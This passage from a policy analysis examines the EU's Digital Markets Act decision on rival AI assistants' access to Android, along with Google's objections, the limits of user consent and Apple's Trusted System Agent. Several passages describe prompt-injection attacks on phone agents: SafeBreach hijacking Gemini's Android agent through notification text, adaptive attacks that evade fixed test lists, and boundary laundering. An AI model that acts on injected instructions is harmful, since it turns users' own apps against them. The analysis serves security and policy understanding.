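The competition argument for the decision is that an assistant needs several kinds of access at once. The user has to be able to start it easily, and it has to know what she is doing, act in her apps, and run fast enough. Wolters Kluwer argues that a gap in any one of these can make fair competition unrealistic. If Ines's preferred assistant finds a better restaurant but can't book the table, she may as well use Gemini for both tasks.

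Bruegel (2026), an economic policy think tank in Brussels, contrasts the DMA with ordinary antitrust cases, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, most people might have settled on the assistant that came with their phone, and its competitors might have given up.

The Commission argues that choice can also improve privacy, because users could pick an assistant that protects their data better. Ines may share Green's worry about assistants from companies that also run a search engine, but she can switch away from Gemini only if another assistant can do the same job.

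Data protection law and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, still apply to every assistant. The Commission counts these laws among the safeguards. They should deter an established company with customers and assets in Europe, but they will do less against a criminal who releases an assistant under a false name and disappears with the data.

Wolters Kluwer argues that the final decision leaves Google too much control. The five restricted features are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a competitor, and Google writes the test for them. Conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" don't set a measurable threshold, so the Commission may struggle to tell whether a refusal is justified. In March 2025, when the Commission decided how iPhones must work with other companies' connected devices, it insisted that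 a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission probably changed its approach because it considers AI agents riskier.

Before the final decision, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposed giving every assistant ordinary access to apps and requiring certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deep access. This alternative could remove Google's control over the test for deep access.

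Neither arrangement settles what to test. Google points out that the European standard for securing AI systems, published in December 2025, doesn't yet cover the risks specific to agents. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that an examiner with four weeks and a fixed list of prompt injections could approve an assistant that a patient attacker can still mislead.

### Google's objections

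Kleidermacher and Liderman, who both work on Android's security and privacy, present Google's case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026). They accept certification in principle but object to three gaps in it.

**Features without certification.** Any app will be able to ask for continuous background access to the microphone, camera and screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that malware developers want exactly this access. A spying app that can read the screen and connect to the internet can copy Ines's messages as she reads them, even without permission to press buttons. An honest assistant with the same access has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, since a stranger's message on the screen may contain a prompt injection.

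The app will still need the user's consent, and Google may still require encryption and keep the app's processes separate from others. But Google's own services currently reach the sensors with lighter consent procedures and fewer privacy indicators than other apps, and The Hacker News reports that rivals will get the same treatment. To strengthen these protections, Google could propose stricter prompts for all apps, including Gemini, if it can justify them, or it could ask the Commission to move ambient data to the restricted list, for which it has to show good cause. Google seems to have a good case for moving the data, given how much an app can learn from a microphone and a screen alone.

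Google can observe attacks across many phones, while an outside examiner sees an assistant only when it applies for access. If criminals took over a popular assistant, Google would be in the best position to notice and cut off its access. Kleidermacher and Liderman therefore want the authorities' tests to inform Google's decisions, but want Google and the phone makers to keep the final say on whether to approve, suspend or revoke access.

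That arrangement would be the quickest in an emergency, but it would also let Google remove a competitor and explain why later. Kleidermacher and Liderman overstate the problem when they claim that outside certification happens "without any oversight" by Google. Google writes the terms, approves the examiners, and can suspend an assistant if it has enough evidence.

If users can override the certification requirement, a caller who claims to be from Ines's bank could persuade her to install a "security assistant" and switch off the requirement for it. The caller's app could then operate her other apps. Malicious apps already exploit Android's accessibility features in a similar way, and the override would give attackers another way to do this. Google could put a clear warning on the override, but the warning might not help while the caller is telling her to ignore it.

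Vetting an assistant's maker also doesn't stop prompt injection. The security company SafeBreach used the text of notifications to hijack the agent through which Gemini controls Android, without installing any malicious app. Google reduced the problem in November 2025, before SafeBreach published the attack in June 2026. The attack supports Google's warning about giving more assistants access to notifications, but it also shows that Google's own assistant can have the same weakness.

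In September 2026, Google appealed against the Android decision and another that requires it to share search data with competitors. According to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes, Google also asked the court for temporary relief, reportedly only from the duty to share search data. The court hadn't ruled on that request by 2 November. Unless the court suspends the Android decision, Google has to publish the draft certification terms in February while its appeal continues.

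### Who gains from each position

If Google wins its appeal, Gemini will keep an advantage on the phones of about 60% of European mobile users. Google's competitors have just as much to gain if the decision stands. The Commission emphasises smaller companies, but the likely beneficiaries include ChatGPT and Claude, which, together with Perplexity, already have tens of millions of daily users on Android.

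Twelve security specialists signed Google's statement, which calls for closer consultation with people in their field. Several of them work for firms that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and TrustCB. Stricter rules could bring these firms more work. They would also need Google's approval to become certification authorities, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Hacker News describes certification as free, so it is unclear who would pay the authorities. Another signatory works for NCC Group, which reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, as described in the previous section.

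The signatures are weaker evidence than a review by experts with no business interest in the outcome. The signers' warnings may still be right, and firms that test phones for a living know a lot about how attackers break into them.

### Whether consent protects the user

Consent is the main protection for the six features that don't require certification, and the only one left when a user overrides the certification requirement for the other five. Apple (2026) criticized this reliance on consent in its response to the April draft, arguing that people can't meaningfully manage permissions that last a long time, cover the whole system, and interact across several apps.

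Suppose Ines lets an assistant see her screen so that it can translate a menu. The same permission may cover her banking app the next day and a friend's message about his divorce the day after. She agreed once, with a menu in mind, and her friend never agreed. If she also lets the assistant run in the background, she may see no sign that it is still running. The experiments on approval fatigue in an earlier section are another reason to doubt that people notice a bad request. However, those experiments tested single actions, and people may read a rare permission screen more carefully.

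Apple submitted its response in May, two months before the Commission added certification. Its complaint about relying only on consent therefore no longer applies to the restricted features, but it still applies to the microphone and the screen.

Apple argues that the operating system should limit what reaches each app, for example by never capturing sensitive screens. It says the company behind the system has both the means and the incentive to do this, while app developers don't. Apple is right about the means, since only the operating system can enforce a limit on every app. But it could enforce the same limit on Siri, Gemini and their rivals, so the argument supports strong limits for every assistant more than special access for the platform's own.

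The Commission can fairly reply that if people can't judge what they are consenting to, this is just as true when the request comes from Gemini or Siri. If Ines isn't asked, Google or Apple decides for her, and both companies make money from the decision. Consent seems suited to choosing an assistant, as long as technical limits protect her from the worst results of a bad choice.

### Apple's Trusted System Agent

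Apple has proposed giving rival assistants access only through an intermediary, which *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) calls the Trusted System Agent. Through it, they could use the same features as Siri AI, Apple's upgraded Siri. Apple has described the design only in outline, but the dinner example might work like this.

1. Ines asks a rival assistant on her iPhone to arrange the dinner.
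2. The assistant can't open her calendar, so it asks Apple's agent whether she is free on Friday evening.
3. Apple's agent reads the calendar and answers "yes". It doesn't pass on the titles or notes of her appointments.
4. The assistant asks Apple's agent to book a table at Lume with a deposit of at most 40 euros.
5. Apple's agent checks whether the request is safe and matches what Ines wants. It may ask her to confirm.
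6. Apple's agent makes the booking in the restaurant app and reports the result to the assistant.

This would protect Ines from a dishonest assistant that tried to copy her whole calendar. It would also keep the stranger's invitation away from the rival's model, much as FIDES keeps untrusted text away from its planning model. Apple could fix a flaw or block a new type of attack in one place, without waiting for every assistant's maker to act.

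But Apple's agent would also read the invitation. Apple describes the agent as "AI-native", so it would presumably use a language model, and a prompt injection that works on it could affect the users of every assistant. In step 5, if the agent has only the rival assistant's account of Ines's request, a misled assistant can also pass on a hostile instruction as if it came from her. This is the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues described. To prevent it, the agent would need a trustworthy record of her own words.

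The design would also give Apple a lot of power over its competitors. Apple could learn what their customers ask for, decide which actions rival assistants may request, and set the rules for refusing a request. If a booking took ten seconds longer because it went through Apple's agent, Ines might blame the rival assistant. Apple says that rivals would be as easy to start as its own assistant and could compete on the quality of their AI. That would be easier to believe if Siri AI had to send its requests through the same agent under the same rules, but Apple did not promise this in its announcement.

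### Siri AI in the EU

Apple offered to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the Trusted System Agent for rivals over 18 months. It says the Commission rejected this and all its other proposals. Apple then announced on 8 June 2026 that it would withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple Watches in the EU don't get it either, because they must be paired with an iPhone that has it.

The Commission denies that the DMA prevents Apple from launching Siri AI. According to BuzzArena's *iOS 27.3 : la nouvelle version de Siri AI est là*, the Commission says Apple hadn't proposed a solution that complied with the rules. That leaves it unclear which part of the plan was unacceptable, but the 18-month wait for rivals is an obvious candidate. Siri AI would have had full access from the first day while its rivals waited, and by the end many users might have had no reason to switch.

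Apple warned that the Commission's interpretation would give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a phone. The Android decision five weeks later allows less access than that, since it lets Google require certification for most kinds of action inside apps. The decision doesn't bind Apple, and Apple's system differs from Android, but it suggests the Commission would accept some vetting on iPhones too.

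Some observers doubt that security was Apple's only reason. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, a German commentary, suggests that Siri AI may not have been finished and that the EU was convenient to blame. But Apple has offered Siri AI on Macs in the EU since September, so an unfinished product can't be the whole explanation. The Mac release also raises a question about Apple's security argument, because programs on a personal computer can often reach more of the user's data than phone apps can.

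In early November, Apple released a test version of iOS 27.3 that lets all developers connect their apps to Siri AI. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, a German news report, lists table reservations among Apple's examples. The change lets Siri AI use more apps but doesn't give other assistants any new access to the iPhone, so it didn't settle the dispute. Apple confirmed that Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU.

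Apple now describes its talks with the EU as "constructive" but hasn't given a launch date. On 8 November, mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026) ruled out a German launch of Siri AI before the end of the year and guessed that it would arrive in March 2027 with iOS 27.5.
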